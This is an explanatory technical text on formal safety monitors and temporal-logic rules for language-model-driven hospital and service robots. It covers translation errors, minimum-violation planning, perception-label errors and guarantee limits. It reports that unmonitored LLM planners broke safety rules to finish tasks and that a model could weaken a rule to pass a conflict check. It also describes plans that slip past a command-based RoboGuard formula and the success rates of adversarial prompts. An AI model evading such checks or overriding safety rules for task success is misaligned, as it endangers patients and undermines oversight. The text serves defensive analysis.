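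People who don't read formulas also have to be able to understand the core. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) describes a system that takes commands in plain language and computes a controller if the task is possible. Otherwise, it gives the user a short explanation, also in plain language. The paper's example is a hospital assistant. For the laboratory task, a useful explanation would be "I can't reach the laboratory without entering the operating room, which rule 4 forbids." The explanation has to include the missing door, because the two rules alone look compatible.

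Yang and colleagues suggest the same kind of feedback for Safety Chip when the robot's language system also translates the task into LTL. The user could then learn about a conflict as soon as the system interprets the command. An ordinary language-model planner doesn't translate the task into a formula, so the conflict becomes apparent only when the monitor keeps rejecting actions.

Other explanations come from the search for a plan and don't name any formulas. *Why Can't You Do That HAL?* uses simplified versions of a planning problem to explain briefly why it has no solution, and tests these explanations with users. For example, if a map that shows only floors and lifts has no route, the full map has none either, and the failure is easier to explain on the simple map. Li, Siva and colleagues (2023) gave a robot a motion planner that can prove no acceptable route exists, so the robot can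 explain when people's privacy prevents it from going somewhere.

### Conflicts that come from the translation

When a language model writes the formulas, a clash may only mean that it misread a sentence. Andresel and colleagues gave their toolchain LTLGuard three requirements that really do contradict each other: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made. They then reworded the second requirement in five ways that seem equivalent. With one version of the toolchain, the six wordings produced three different results:

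| Wording of the second requirement | Result | Are the formulas contradictory? |
|---|---|---|
| "requests will not be granted", "requests are not granted" | correct formulas | yes |
| "no request shall be granted", "requests shall not be granted" | `G ¬request` instead of `G ¬granted` | yes, for the wrong reason |
| "requests are never granted", "requests will never be granted" | correct formulas joined with "or" | no |

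The satisfiability test reported a conflict for four of the six wordings, but in two of those cases the conflict came from a translation error. For the last two wordings, the test missed the real conflict because the translation used "or". Another version of the toolchain correctly used "and". Six wordings of one sentence are too few to show how often such errors happen, but they show that the test can report a conflict caused by a translation error and can miss a real one.

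The core can help tell a real conflict from a mistranslation. With the correct formulas, the core contains all three requirements. With the mistranslation `G ¬request`, it contains only the second and third, but their English versions, "no request shall be granted" and "some request will be made", don't contradict each other. An engineer who reads the English sentences behind the core can therefore spot the error without checking every formula.

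Feeding the core back to the language model, as LTLGuard does, is reasonable if the model made a mistake. But if the conflict is real, the model can remove it by weakening a rule. For example, it could replace `G ¬station` with `F ¬station`, which only requires the robot to be outside the station at some point. The formulas would pass the next test, and the robot could drive into a closed room. A person should therefore approve any change the model makes to remove a conflict.

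### Three contradictory commands

Yang and colleagues tested Safety Chip on three commands whose safety rules contradicted the task. The plain-language planner and Code as Policies, which had no monitor, were told to obey the rules but broke them while trying to complete the task. Safety Chip aborted without entering an unsafe state.

As in the earlier tests, the system avoided unsafe states because its design rules them out. Its giving up instead of trying forever is more informative, but three successes are weak evidence that it does so reliably. A system that failed to abort properly in 63% of such cases would still pass three independent tests 5% of the time. The planners without a monitor used GPT-4 from 2023, so their failures don't show how a current model would react to a contradiction.

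Aborting also treats every conflict alike. The robot gives up whether the task requires it to enter the operating room during surgery or cross a freshly mopped floor.

### Finding the least bad plan

A car that has to pass a parked vehicle may need to leave its lane, and most people would accept that to avoid a collision. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, use this example to motivate a planner that keeps the most important rules when it can't keep them all. The designer gives every rule a reward, which the robot earns only if its trace satisfies the rule. The planner then works as follows:

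1. A program translates each rule into its own automaton.
2. It combines these into one large automaton with a layer for each rule. A run collects a rule's reward by entering its layer, and it can leave the layer only by satisfying that rule's acceptance condition. It can also skip the layer and give up the reward.
3. The program combines this automaton with the map, as in ordinary synthesis.
4. It searches the product for the loop that earns the highest total reward.

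Testing every subset of n rules could take 2ⁿ searches, or 1,024 for ten rules. Tůmová and colleagues need only one search, but in the worst case the product still grows exponentially with the total length of the formulas.

The planner scores each plan by adding up the rewards for the rules it keeps. The total reward across all rules is fixed, so the plan with the highest score is also the one whose broken rules have the lowest total reward. We can therefore treat each reward as a penalty for breaking its rule. For plans that end, the problem becomes a search for the path with the lowest total penalty. The planner lets the robot enter a rule's "violated" state but adds that rule's penalty to the path. It adds the same penalty if a duty under the rule is still pending when the plan stops.

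Suppose a robot has to take medicine from the pharmacy to a ward. One route leads through an isolation corridor and then the disinfection station. The other leads through a visitors' area and doesn't pass the station. The hospital has three rules:

- `G ¬isolation`, with a cost of 5: stay out of the isolation corridor.
- `(¬ward) W disinfected`, with a cost of 3: disinfect before entering the ward.
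- `G ¬visitors`, with a cost of 3: stay out of the visitors' area.

| | Plan A: isolation corridor | Plan B: visitors' area |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation rule (5) | broken | kept |
| Disinfection rule (3) | kept | broken |
| Visitors rule (3) | kept | broken |
| Total cost | 5 | 6 |

The planner chooses plan A if it adds up the penalties for broken rules, but plan B if the hospital ranks the rules strictly in the order listed, because keeping the first rule then matters more than keeping both of the others.

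Tůmová and colleagues show that the same algorithm can produce a strict ranking. With *n* rules, rule *i* gets the reward 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ. For three rules the rewards are 4, 2 and 1, so plan A now has a penalty of 4 and plan B has a penalty of 3. Each rule is worth more than all the rules below it together, because 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ is 1 more than the sum of the smaller powers of two.

With a strict ranking, the designer doesn't have to decide whether isolation gets a weight of 5 or 7. But the planner would break any number of lower rules to keep one higher rule, even if the higher one is only slightly more important. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a specification that sorts the rules into priority levels and also gives each rule a weight. A hospital could put rules about injury in the top level and use weights for trade-offs between minor rules.

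Failing the task needs a penalty too. If the penalty for a missed delivery is 4, the plan with the lowest penalty in the example is to stay in the pharmacy. If it is 10, the robot takes plan A. This penalty therefore determines whether the robot refuses or compromises, and it should depend on which medicine the robot is carrying.

Tůmová and colleagues tested their planner on a simulated military mission that awarded 10 points for each of three captured units rescued and 1 point for each of three vehicles brought home intact. No plan could rescue all three units. The planner sacrificed an aerial vehicle to rescue two, because a rescue earned more points than a vehicle's safe return.

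Under their rewards, a car that crosses the line once loses the whole reward for "always stay in the lane" and earns nothing by going back, because a trace either satisfies the rule or doesn't. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013) instead minimises a "level of unsafety" along a continuous path. In its test, an autonomous golf cart overtook a stalled vehicle and then returned to the correct lane, although the best route without road rules would have cut through the oncoming lane.

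Minimum-violation planning can also make a mistranslated rule more dangerous. Suppose the station is closed and the translator has written `(¬ward) U station`, which requires the robot to visit the station whether or not it enters the ward. An ordinary planner would report a conflict. A minimum-violation planner might send the robot into the closed station because breaking the closure rule carries the smallest penalty, even though a correct translation would have let the robot obey every rule.

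### Who should decide?

In their 2026 tutorial, Tumova and colleagues list options for when a search finds no plan. Someone can revise the rules, accept the smallest violation, add assumptions about the surroundings or give the robot new skills. They also warn that the failure may come from an overly cautious model or an incomplete search method, in which case the task may still be possible. There is disagreement over who should choose among these options.

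In minimum-violation planning, the designer sets the priorities in advance. The robot then resolves the same conflict the same way every time, and the hospital can review the priorities before anyone depends on them. But the designer has to compare harms without knowing the situation the robot will face. A penalty of 3 for skipping disinfection may be reasonable on an ordinary ward but too low on one for patients with weak immune systems.

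Another option is to ask the user. *Robot-Initiated Specification Repair through Grounded Language Interaction* (2017) describes a robot that works out which assumptions about its surroundings would make an impossible task possible. It then uses questions that refer to nearby objects to ask the user to approve those assumptions. In the hallway example, the robot could ask whether the person in r5 will leave.

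The person on the spot can probably answer a question about a fact. But "May I enter the ward without disinfecting?" is a request for permission, which a visitor or a hurried nurse may not have the authority to give. If any user can waive a rule, an attacker can too. Asking also takes time and fails if nobody answers.

Safety Chip refuses the task when there is a conflict. Refusal requires no weights and gives users no way to talk the robot out of a rule. It leaves the work undone, so it suits a robot that hasn't started yet, as long as someone else can do the job.

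The language model could also weigh the rules itself, and it can consider circumstances that no formula mentions, such as a patient's pain. But its decision may change with the wording of the request, and in Yang and colleagues' three tests, the planners that had to reconcile the rules with the task by themselves always pursued the task. A model is better suited to describing the options to a person, while the planning software works out which rules each option would break.

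These approaches work best together. The designer can mark the rules that nobody may break and prioritize the rest, and the robot can ask about facts and refuse when no permitted plan remains. An algorithm can't decide which rules belong in which group, so the hospital still has to make that decision.

### When stopping breaks a rule

Refusal is riskier once the robot is moving, because it has to stop somewhere. A robot that stops in a corridor may block a bed or a fire exit. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) includes avoiding unrecoverable task states in its definition of safety, so a robot that stands still is not automatically safe. This objection also applies to RoboGuard's fallback, which allows standing still.

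The hospital can write this down as a rule: `G (corridor → F ¬corridor)`. On a finite trace, it means that no plan may end in the corridor. Suppose the robot is in the corridor with the medicine when the station door jams. It has three options:

| Option | Rules broken |
|---|---|
| stop in the corridor | delivery rule, corridor rule |
| return to the pharmacy | delivery rule |
| enter the ward without disinfecting | disinfection rule |

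Stopping is worse than returning to the pharmacy, however the rules are weighted, because it breaks the same rule and one more. A system that can only halt when rules conflict would still stop. The choice between the other two options depends on whether a late dose or an infection is more dangerous for this patient, so the robot should return to the pharmacy and alert someone who can judge that.

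Before each action, the system's search can also check that the robot will still have a route to a place where it is allowed to stop if the task fails. Here, the pharmacy would qualify as long as the corridor stays open.

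## What if the robot is wrong about what is in front of it?

If a bed blocks the corridor but the map shows it empty, the search for a way back to the pharmacy finds a route that doesn't exist. Every method described so far depends on correct labels in the same way. The automaton accepts only true or false for each atomic proposition. For one such as "the person is in the corridor", the labelling function has to derive that value from a camera, a laser scanner or last week's map. If it gets the value wrong, the automaton still computes the right verdict for the trace it receives, but that trace doesn't match what happened.

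### Where the labels come from

In Safety Chip's simulated tests, the labels came straight from the simulator, so the 100% safety rate says nothing about perception errors.

RoboGuard relies on the robot's map. Ravichandran and colleagues created the maps for their simulated tests themselves, so those tests never included a person the mapping software had missed. They write that a badly compromised map would cause safety failures.

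Some newer systems use a vision-language model to label what the robot sees. A program sends the model an image and a question, such as "Is the cup on the table?", and uses the answer as the label. Nobody has to train a cup detector first, so the rules can mention almost anything that has a name.

Some propositions can't be read from a single image, however good the model is. *PDDL-ART* (2026) gives the example of a robot that changes the oil in an engine. The cap is fastened both before and after the job, so the system may need a proposition such as `IsOpenedOnce` to tell the two states apart. The hospital's `disinfected` has the same problem, because a disinfected robot looks like any other robot. Its label has to come from the station's records, a recording of the spraying, or the robot's memory of what it did.

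### A ball below a table

Quartey (2026), in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, describes a system called LIMP that ties propositions to views the robot has already recorded. One instruction asks a robot to get the blue ball from under the table and leave it beside a conifer. The formula for this task contains the proposition `near[blue_ball :: isbelow(table)]`, which means that the robot is near a blue ball that is below a table. LIMP finds the ball as follows:

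1. The robot moves through the area and records colour images, the distance to each pixel, and the position of the camera.
2. A detector searches the images for blue balls and tables, and a second model outlines each one.
3. A program takes the centre pixel of each outline and uses its distance and the camera's position to compute a point in space.
4. The program compares every ball with every table. `isbelow` is true if the ball's point is lower than the table's by more than a fixed threshold. The program drops any ball that is below no table.
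5. `near` is true when the robot is within a set distance of a ball that remains.

The last two steps are simple arithmetic, but they can still give a wrong answer. `isbelow` compares heights and ignores horizontal distance, so a ball on the lawn ten metres from the table also counts as below it. If there are two balls on the ground, the robot may fetch the wrong one. `isinfrontof` compares positions along one axis of the map, so its result depends on where the map's origin is, and the person giving the instruction may be standing somewhere else.

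According to Quartey, most errors in this part of the system come from the detector, which mistakes one kind of object for another. Users can inspect the chosen objects in a three-dimensional view, but they can't correct them there.

Some of these errors probably reach the plans. On 39 instructions with both spatial descriptions and rules about order, LIMP put the subgoals in the right order for 92% but satisfied every constraint for only 79%. About five plans therefore had the right order but still broke a constraint. The language model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, may have caused some of these failures by misreading a description.

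### Five ways to get a label wrong

| Failure | Example | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|
| Object missed | A linen trolley hides a patient. | `person_in_corridor` is false, and the robot drives at full speed. |
| Object wrongly identified | The detector takes a coat stand for a person. | The robot waits for the coat stand to leave. |
| Label out of date | The map shows a patient in room 4, but she left ten minutes ago. | The rule protects an empty room. |
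| Outside the vocabulary | A sheet of glass leans against the wall, and no proposition mentions glass. | No formula can forbid hitting it. |
| Borderline case | A patient stands in a doorway with one foot in the corridor. | The label flips between true and false. |

A missed object is especially serious in RoboGuard because it generates its rules from the map. In most systems, missing a person makes one proposition false, but in RoboGuard it can remove the rule. In the collision trial described earlier, no formula about a person existed until the mapping software added the person to the map. If the software had never added the person, the automaton would have had no such rule to enforce, and the log would have shown a plan that passed every check. A permanent rule such as `G (person_within_1m → stopped)` would still have applied, and any sensor that detected the person could have triggered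 it.

A robot's own actions make its map out of date. Once it has moved the blue ball to the conifer, a planner that still uses the first map will look under the table, 3.7 metres from the ball. Quartey's second system, REALM, updates the map after each plan by moving the ball to where the plan should have left it. In a simulated test, the program then found the ball in 15 views of the new map, within 2 centimetres of the predicted place. But the program had rendered those views from a scene updated with the prediction and with computer-generated images, so the match doesn't show whether a real gripper would have dropped the ball on the way. Quartey also distinguishes planned results from observed ones.

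The robot's information about where people are can be out of date. CORE's vision-language model needs 4.1 seconds per image, and in that time a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost 6 metres. Sampling can also miss events. Tumova and colleagues describe traces that record the labels at fixed intervals, so if someone crosses the corridor between two samples, the trace doesn't include it.

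Borderline cases are easier to handle when the proposition rests on a measurement. Tumova and colleagues define a quantity called robustness for STL formulas, which gives the margin by which a trace satisfies or violates a rule. For "always stay at least 1 metre from people", it is

ρ = minimum over time of (distance − 1 metre).

A closest measured distance of 1.05 metres gives a margin of ρ = 0.05 metres. If every measurement can be off by up to 0.1 metres, so can ρ, and the robot may have come as close as 0.95 metres. Accepting only plans with a margin of at least 0.1 metres solves this problem, but it doesn't help with propositions that have no agreed boundary, such as "near". LIMP can use a fixed distance for "near" or have the language model set one based on the instruction. In the second case, the same scene can receive different labels for different requests.

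Even with accurate camera data, a robot can get a proposition wrong because the test for it is wrong. Li and colleagues report that, in an analysis of failed robot episodes, about a quarter involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

### How one wrong reading spreads

A monitor that checks four propositions after each of five actions takes 20 readings. If each reading is correct with probability 0.99, independently of the others, the chance that all 20 are correct is 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

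| Accuracy of each reading | Chance that all 20 are correct |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

Real perception errors cluster because a dirty lens or a dark corridor spoils many readings in a row. At the same average accuracy, clustered errors leave more plans with no errors than scattered errors would, but the remaining plans have several errors each.

The damage from a wrong reading depends on the rule. Once the automaton for the disinfection rule, `(¬ward) W disinfected`, enters "released", it stays there, so one false "yes" has a permanent effect. The next table shows two cases, each with one wrong reading. The dispenser is empty in the first case and works in the second.

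| Event | Empty dispenser: `disinfected` | State | Working dispenser: `disinfected` | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robot arrives at the station | false | waiting | false | waiting |
| robot uses the dispenser | true (wrong) | released | false (wrong) | waiting |
| system takes another reading | false | released | true | released |
| robot enters the ward | false | released | true | released |

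With the empty dispenser, the robot carries germs into the ward and the monitor raises no alarm, even though the last two readings were correct. The false alarm about the working dispenser makes the robot take one extra step.

Taking more readings makes the dangerous error, a false release, more likely, because a single false "yes" is enough to cause it. If 1% of readings on an undisinfected robot are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of a false release is 18% after 20 readings and 63% after 100.

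The stricter rule `G (ward → disinfected)` avoids this. It uses the reading only while the robot is in the ward, so a false "yes" at the station has no lasting effect. But a single false "no" inside the ward permanently puts the automaton in the "violated" state. A monitor that requires a reachable accepting state would then reject every further action, even though the robot has not broken the rule.

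False positives can also cause problems under the other hospital rules. A false positive for `operating_room` also locks the monitor. One for `medicine_delivered` cancels the duty to deliver, so the robot may stop while the patient is waiting. One for `medicine_taken` creates a duty to deliver medicine the robot doesn't have. Engineers can find these cases before the robot is in use by changing one label at a time in sample traces and rerunning the automaton. The results show which propositions need the most reliable sensors.

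### How accurate are vision-language models?

In *SkillWrapper* (2025), a vision-language model invents propositions for a robot's skills and then judges them from camera images. On a Franka robot arm, it judged four of the six propositions correctly every time and each of the other two only 60% of the time, for an average of 87%. But if a step depends on all six and the errors are independent, the model gets them all right only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). Planning succeeded much less often than the accuracy of the individual answers would suggest. One reason *SkillWrapper* gives is that a single flipped truth value can make a symbolic plan fail.

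Judging how objects are related is harder than judging which objects are present. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) measures both with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses items or invents them. On real photographs of stacked blocks, five configurations scored between 0.474 and 1.000 for listing the objects and between 0.264 and 1.000 for the relations. Two of the five scored perfectly on relations, so some current systems can do this well. But blocks on a table are a much tidier scene than a hospital corridor, and the smaller models did worse on real images.

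Judging whether an action worked is harder still. The best judge in the benchmark that Li and colleagues cite had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures. Suppose a judge is 77% accurate on both and watches 100 disinfections, ten of which fail. It would reject about 21 of the 90 successes, which wastes time, and approve about two of the ten failures. Under the disinfection rule, the robot could then enter the ward after either of those two failures.

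These figures measure correct answers and completed tasks, so we have to infer the effect on safety. The closest thing to direct evidence comes from CORE's trials on a robot dog, where perception errors caused three of the four failures.

### Keeping probabilities in the map

Instead of forcing every sighting into a yes or a no, the robot can store its uncertainty and plan with it. Kantaros, Kalluraya and colleagues (2020), in *Perception-based Temporal Logic Planning in Uncertain Semantic Maps*, give every object *i* on the map a normal distribution over its position *xᵢ* and a probability dᵢ(c) that it belongs to class *c*, such as "person" or "pole". A proposition that means "the robot is near a *c*" is true when

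maxᵢ [P(‖p − xᵢ‖ ≤ r) · dᵢ(c)] ≥ 1 − δ,

where *p* is the robot's position, *r* is the distance that counts as near, and the user chooses δ. If the robot is within 2 metres of an object with probability 0.9, and the object is a person with probability 0.8, the product is 0.72. With a threshold of 0.9, the proposition is false.

If the robot is 72% sure that it is near a person and the threshold is higher than that, the check treats it as not near anyone. This is cautious when the robot is supposed to deliver something to the person, because it has to move closer or look more carefully. But if a rule forbids being near people, the robot would pass the check with a 72% chance of breaking the rule. A prohibition therefore needs a low threshold, such as 0.05. Kantaros and colleagues allow a different threshold for each proposition, partly so that users can give some requirements more weight than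 others.

Taking the maximum causes a second problem for prohibitions. Suppose three objects are nearby, and each has a 4% chance of being a person within 2 metres. The maximum is 4%, which is below the 5% threshold, so the robot may proceed. But if the three are independent, the chance that at least one is a person within 2 metres is 1 − 0.96³, or about 12%. The threshold also applies to each moment separately, so it doesn't limit the risk over a whole journey.

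The method can plan measurements that reduce uncertainty about where objects are. Under its assumptions about the sensors, the planner can compute in advance how much a measurement from a given spot will narrow down an object's position, so it can send a drone to look at a pole before flying past it. It can't predict whether a closer look will show a pole or a person, because that depends on an image the drone hasn't taken yet. The robot therefore updates the object classes as it moves and replans when the new map differs too much from the predicted one.

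Kantaros and colleagues assume that the objects stay still, that their number and possible classes are known at the start, and that the size of the sensor's error is known. They discuss ways to relax the assumption of a prior map. But a patient walking down the corridor violates the first assumption, and if the only classes are "person", "door" and "supplies", the robot must misclassify a wheelchair as one of them.

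*Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) applies a related idea to vision-language models. Its system, RoVLaP, keeps the probability the model gives for each proposition and looks for a plan that works in several possible situations. In the hospital, if one of two dispensers is empty and the robot can't tell which, such a plan has the robot use both. This works only if the probabilities are reasonably accurate. If the model gives the true situation a probability near zero, the plan will ignore that situation.

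### A third value

A simpler remedy is to let a proposition be true, false or unknown, where "unknown" means the robot is unsure whether the proposition holds now. The "inconclusive" verdict of the monitors by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart is different, because it means that the outcome still depends on future events, even if every label is certain.

A monitor can handle unknown labels by keeping track of every state the automaton might be in. For the disinfection rule, it works like this:

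1. Before the robot disinfects itself, the only possible state is "waiting".
2. The reading at the dispenser is unclear, so `disinfected` is unknown. The automaton may be in "waiting" or "released".
3. The language model proposes "go to ward". If the robot isn't disinfected, this leads to "violated", so the monitor rejects it.
4. The system takes another reading. A clear "yes" leaves only "released", and the robot may enter. A clear "no" leaves both states possible, and the robot stays out.

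Replacing every unknown value with the more cautious one may be easier than tracking all possible states, but it works only when there is a cautious value. For `disinfected` that value is false, and for `person_in_corridor` it is true. The lift rule, `G (lift_allowed ↔ ¬alarm)`, has no cautious value for `alarm`, because allowing the lift during an alarm breaks the rule and so does forbidding it when there is no alarm. Tracking all possible states exposes this problem, and the system then has to find out whether there is an alarm.

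Labels can also expire. The position of a wall may stay valid for years, while "nobody is in the corridor" could change to unknown after two seconds. Shorter time limits make the robot stop more often. The unknown value helps only when the system detects its uncertainty, because a confident mistake is still labeled true or false.

### How sure is sure enough?

The system needs a measure of confidence to decide when an answer counts as unknown. Many models produce a score between 0 and 1, but Quartey warns that this score is not necessarily a calibrated probability. If the scores are calibrated, 90% of the answers with a score of 0.9, for example, are correct, and someone has to test that separately.

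Conformal prediction, which ConformalNL2LTL uses for translation, can set a threshold without assuming that the scores are calibrated. For "the corridor is clear", the dangerous mistake is to answer yes when someone is there, so the hospital can calibrate on exactly those cases:

1. Staff collect 99 images of corridors with a person in them.
2. The vision-language model gives each image a score for "the corridor is clear".
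3. The system sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the 95th as the threshold.
4. From then on, the label is true only if the score is above the threshold. Otherwise the system treats it as unknown.

If a new image with a person in it comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking (ties aside), so it has at most a 5% chance of landing above the 95th score. Using the highest of the 99 scores as the threshold lowers this to 1%. To reach 0.1%, the hospital needs at least 999 images.

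A thousand frames from one video don't count as 999 separate cases, because they show much the same scene. The guarantee also fails if staff took the pictures by day and the robot works at night. It applies to a single judgement, averaged over situations like those pictured, so a robot that checks the corridor every second has many chances to get a false "clear".

### Looking again

A robot can gather more evidence before taking a step it can't undo. *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) describes a system that prompts a vision-language model with five wordings of the same question about an image and takes a majority vote. If the answers largely agree, the system also checks whether the view is good enough to trust them. If it isn't, the robot moves to a new viewpoint.

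The five wordings protect against errors caused by how a question is phrased. They can't reveal a patient hidden behind the linen trolley, because all five questions are about the same image. The question about the view is meant to catch this, but the same model answers it.

A second viewpoint helps to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's. If the model misses a person in the corridor 5% of the time from each viewpoint, requiring two clear reports lowers the rate to 0.25% when the errors are independent. The rate falls only to about 2.6% if half of the errors come from situations that cause the model to miss the person from every angle. Requiring two clear reports also makes the robot wait needlessly more often. If the model wrongly reports a person in 5% of empty corridors from each viewpoint, and these errors are independent, the robot waits needlessly almost 10% of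 the time.

Handling an object can confirm what a robot can't establish by sight. In the system by Albinhassan and colleagues, a vision-language model may propose that the apple is in the fridge, but the system records this as a fact only after it is supported by views from several positions or by a successful interaction, such as picking the apple up and putting it back. If the evidence conflicts, the robot may inspect again. Albinhassan and colleagues caution that this is not a general detector of hallucinations. The system also gathers its facts before carrying out the plan and doesn't recheck them, so it relies on nobody moving the apple in the meantime.

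In a hospital, the monitor should make its last check for disinfection right before the robot enters the ward. At the ward door, it could set `disinfected` to unknown and require a fresh confirmation from the station's records. This only works with the stricter rule, `G (ward → disinfected)`, because the original rule stops checking the label once it has been true. If the records don't confirm the disinfection, the robot goes back to the station and repeats it, which takes a few minutes.

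## What exactly is guaranteed when a plan passes?

With a fresh confirmation from the station's records, the hospital has one correct label at the ward door. The delivery can still go wrong because of a missing rule, a mistranslated formula, a weak gripper or a bug in the checker. One conditional sentence covers all of these:

A robot given an approved plan will cause none of the relevant harms if the rules cover all of those harms, the formulas express the rules accurately, the labels are correct, every action has the effect the model predicts, the robot's motion carries out the plan, and the checker works correctly.

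The check by itself establishes only that, in the model, the plan produces a trace that satisfies the formulas. This result depends only on the checker being correct. The other five conditions connect the trace to the building, and the checker can't test them because its only inputs are the formulas and the trace.

### Two published guarantees

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that RoboGuard produces a plan that is safe "as determined by the safety specifications". This theorem would hold even for a guard with no rules, because every plan satisfies an empty specification. RoboGuard came close to having no rules at the start of the collision trial, when the map did not yet contain any people. The 2.3% of strong attacks that succeeded in simulation don't contradict the theorem, because the resulting plans satisfied the formulas the second model had written. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge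 that safety depends on how well these formulas match the designer's understanding of safety. Their theorem therefore covers one of the six conditions, the correctness of the checking algorithm.

Yang and colleagues name more of the conditions for Safety Chip's guarantee. They write that the monitor can detect any violation in advance if the system has "perfect truth value functions and transition model", where the truth value functions are whatever supplies the labels. For the robot tests, they also assumed correct formulas and no mechanical failures. The guarantee also requires that the designer has thought of every relevant rule and that the monitor's software has no bugs, but they don't list these two conditions.

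A hospital that took its labels from a camera instead of a simulator could state the same guarantee, but the conditions for that guarantee would be met less often.

### Harms no rule mentions

In another test of RoboGuard, Ravichandran and colleagues replaced the usual three rules with two for a disaster-response robot: do not obstruct first responders, and avoid hazardous areas. They dropped the privacy rule because the robot has to search for victims. But they also dropped the rule against harming people, so a plan to drive into a survivor could pass unless the second model interpreted one of the remaining rules as forbidding it.

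The test couldn't reveal this gap in the rules, because the adversarial prompts only asked the robot to block an exit or enter a forbidden area. These prompts succeeded in 97.5% of cases without RoboGuard and in 2.5% with it. The figures measure how well RoboGuard enforces its rules, but not whether those rules are sufficient.

The first three rules for the hospital robot have similar gaps. The robot can take the wrong medicine to the right ward, wake every patient at three in the morning or park in front of a fire extinguisher, and its plan will still pass. A checklist can help people find missing rules. Kim and colleagues, for example, divide safety into four areas:

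- physical harm to people, objects or the robot;
- the order of steps, their preconditions and the ability to recover;
- situations in which the robot should no longer act on its own;
- dangerous or misunderstood instructions.

The hospital's rules mainly cover where the robot goes and in what order, and none covers misunderstood instructions. No algorithm can prove that a list of rules is complete, because a harm nobody thought of appears in neither the formulas nor the model. Even a complete list fails if the translator picks the wrong operator.

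### One command, several movements

The trip to the store through room 4 is one of several ways around a RoboGuard formula that bans a command. In Ravichandran and colleagues' experiments, the planner had three commands that move the robot. `goto` chooses a route and drives to a region, `map_region` drives to a region to look for new objects, and `inspect` drives to the region connected to an object.

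Suppose the only safety formula for the clinic with a person in room 4 is `G ¬goto(room_4)`. Four one-step plans then get these verdicts:

| Plan | Verdict | Where the robot drives |
|---|---|---|
| `goto(room_4)` | rejected | into room 4 |
| `goto(store)` | approved | through room 4 to the store |
| `map_region(room_4)` | approved | into room 4 |
| `inspect(person_1)` | approved | into room 4 |

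The second model can also ban the last three plans, but only if it accounts for every command, object and route that leads into the room.

Rules about staying somewhere have a less obvious problem when they refer to commands instead of the robot's position. RoboGuard's prompt suggests formulas like `G (goto(exit) → F ¬goto(exit))` to prevent the robot from blocking a region. Suppose a plan is `goto(exit)` followed by `inspect(exit_sign)`, where the sign hangs next to the exit. The plan satisfies the formula because the second action is not `goto(exit)`, but the robot is still parked in front of the exit when the plan ends. The position-based formula `G (at_exit → F ¬at_exit)` would reject this plan on a finite trace.

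### When an action fails

A robot can also fail to do what the plan predicts even when it issues only permitted commands. Suppose the medicine bottle slips out of the gripper and breaks in the corridor, but the robot drives on to the ward and performs "put down medicine" with an empty gripper. If the system simply records the predicted effects, it sets `medicine_delivered` to true and counts the delivery rule as satisfied, and no rule covers the broken glass.

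EvoPlan, the system by Nukapotula and colleagues, has this weakness because its program sends the robot the waypoints for an action and then records the effects listed in the planning model. Nukapotula and colleagues state that they do not certify these effects. A weight sensor in the gripper would detect the dropped bottle. A vision model might too, but Li and colleagues warn that learned judges can mark failed actions as successful.

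Sometimes the robot can't carry out the motion at all. EvoPlan's robot completed seven of ten simulated missions that involved searching for objects. Every plan in the other three was valid, but the navigation software repeatedly aborted its attempts to reach a goal.

If a motion failure stops the robot partway through an approved plan, the robot will still have obeyed the prohibitions but may not have fulfilled its duties. If the full plan never takes the robot into the operating room, no part of it does either. But the robot may stop while it is still carrying the medicine, which breaks the delivery rule.

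### A person walks in after the check

The checker may approve a drive through an empty corridor five seconds before a patient steps out of a doorway. The map and the formula were both correct, but the approval is now out of date. A monitor that runs only between actions won't detect the change until the drive is over.

One remedy is to plan for everything that might happen within stated limits. Tumova and colleagues write this condition as

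∃u ∀d ∈ D: Φ(x₀, u, d) ⊨ φ.

Here *x₀* is the starting state, *u* is the robot's control strategy, *d* is a disturbance, and Φ(x₀, u, d) is the resulting movement. The formula means that a single strategy satisfies the specification φ under every disturbance in the set *D*.

No strategy works if the set of disturbances *D* is too large, but if it is too small, a disturbance outside it can be catastrophic. Tumova and colleagues therefore compute the largest set that some strategy can handle for an underwater vehicle. The operator can compare this set with the actual currents to decide whether to launch.

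A hospital could state a similar limit for people. Suppose the robot drives at 0.5 metres per second and needs one second to stop, and people walk at no more than 1.5 metres per second. During that second, the robot covers at most 0.5 metres and a person covers at most 1.5, so a gap of 2 metres is enough if braking starts at once. The guarantee doesn't cover someone who runs at 3 metres per second, but the hospital can know this in advance and move the robot elsewhere during emergencies.

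### What LTL leaves out

LTL can't express this calculation because its traces contain no distances, speeds or times. One robot may pass a patient slowly at 2 metres while another passes quickly at 10 centimetres. If the propositions record only which room a robot is in, and both robots go through the same rooms in the same order, their traces are identical and get the same verdict.

Designers can hide a measurement inside a proposition, such as `person_within_1m`. An LTL formula can then forbid it, but it treats a distance of 99 centimetres the same as 1 centimetre. Other logics include the missing quantities in the formula itself:

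| Rule | Formula | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Disinfect before entering the ward. | `(¬ward) W disinfected` | LTL |
| Deliver medicine within 20 minutes. | `G (medicine_taken → F_[0,1200] medicine_delivered)` | metric temporal logic, which adds clock time to LTL |
| Slow down within a second of coming close to a person. | `G (distance < 2 → F_[0,1] speed ≤ 0.3)` | STL |
| Avoid touching anyone with a probability of at least 99.9%. | `P≥0.999 [G ¬contact]` | a probabilistic logic |

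STL covers both measurements and clock time. It has one robustness value for distances and other measurements, and another for time, which measures how much earlier or later events could happen without changing the verdict. Ordinary STL doesn't express probabilities, so Tumova and colleagues describe separate extensions that do.

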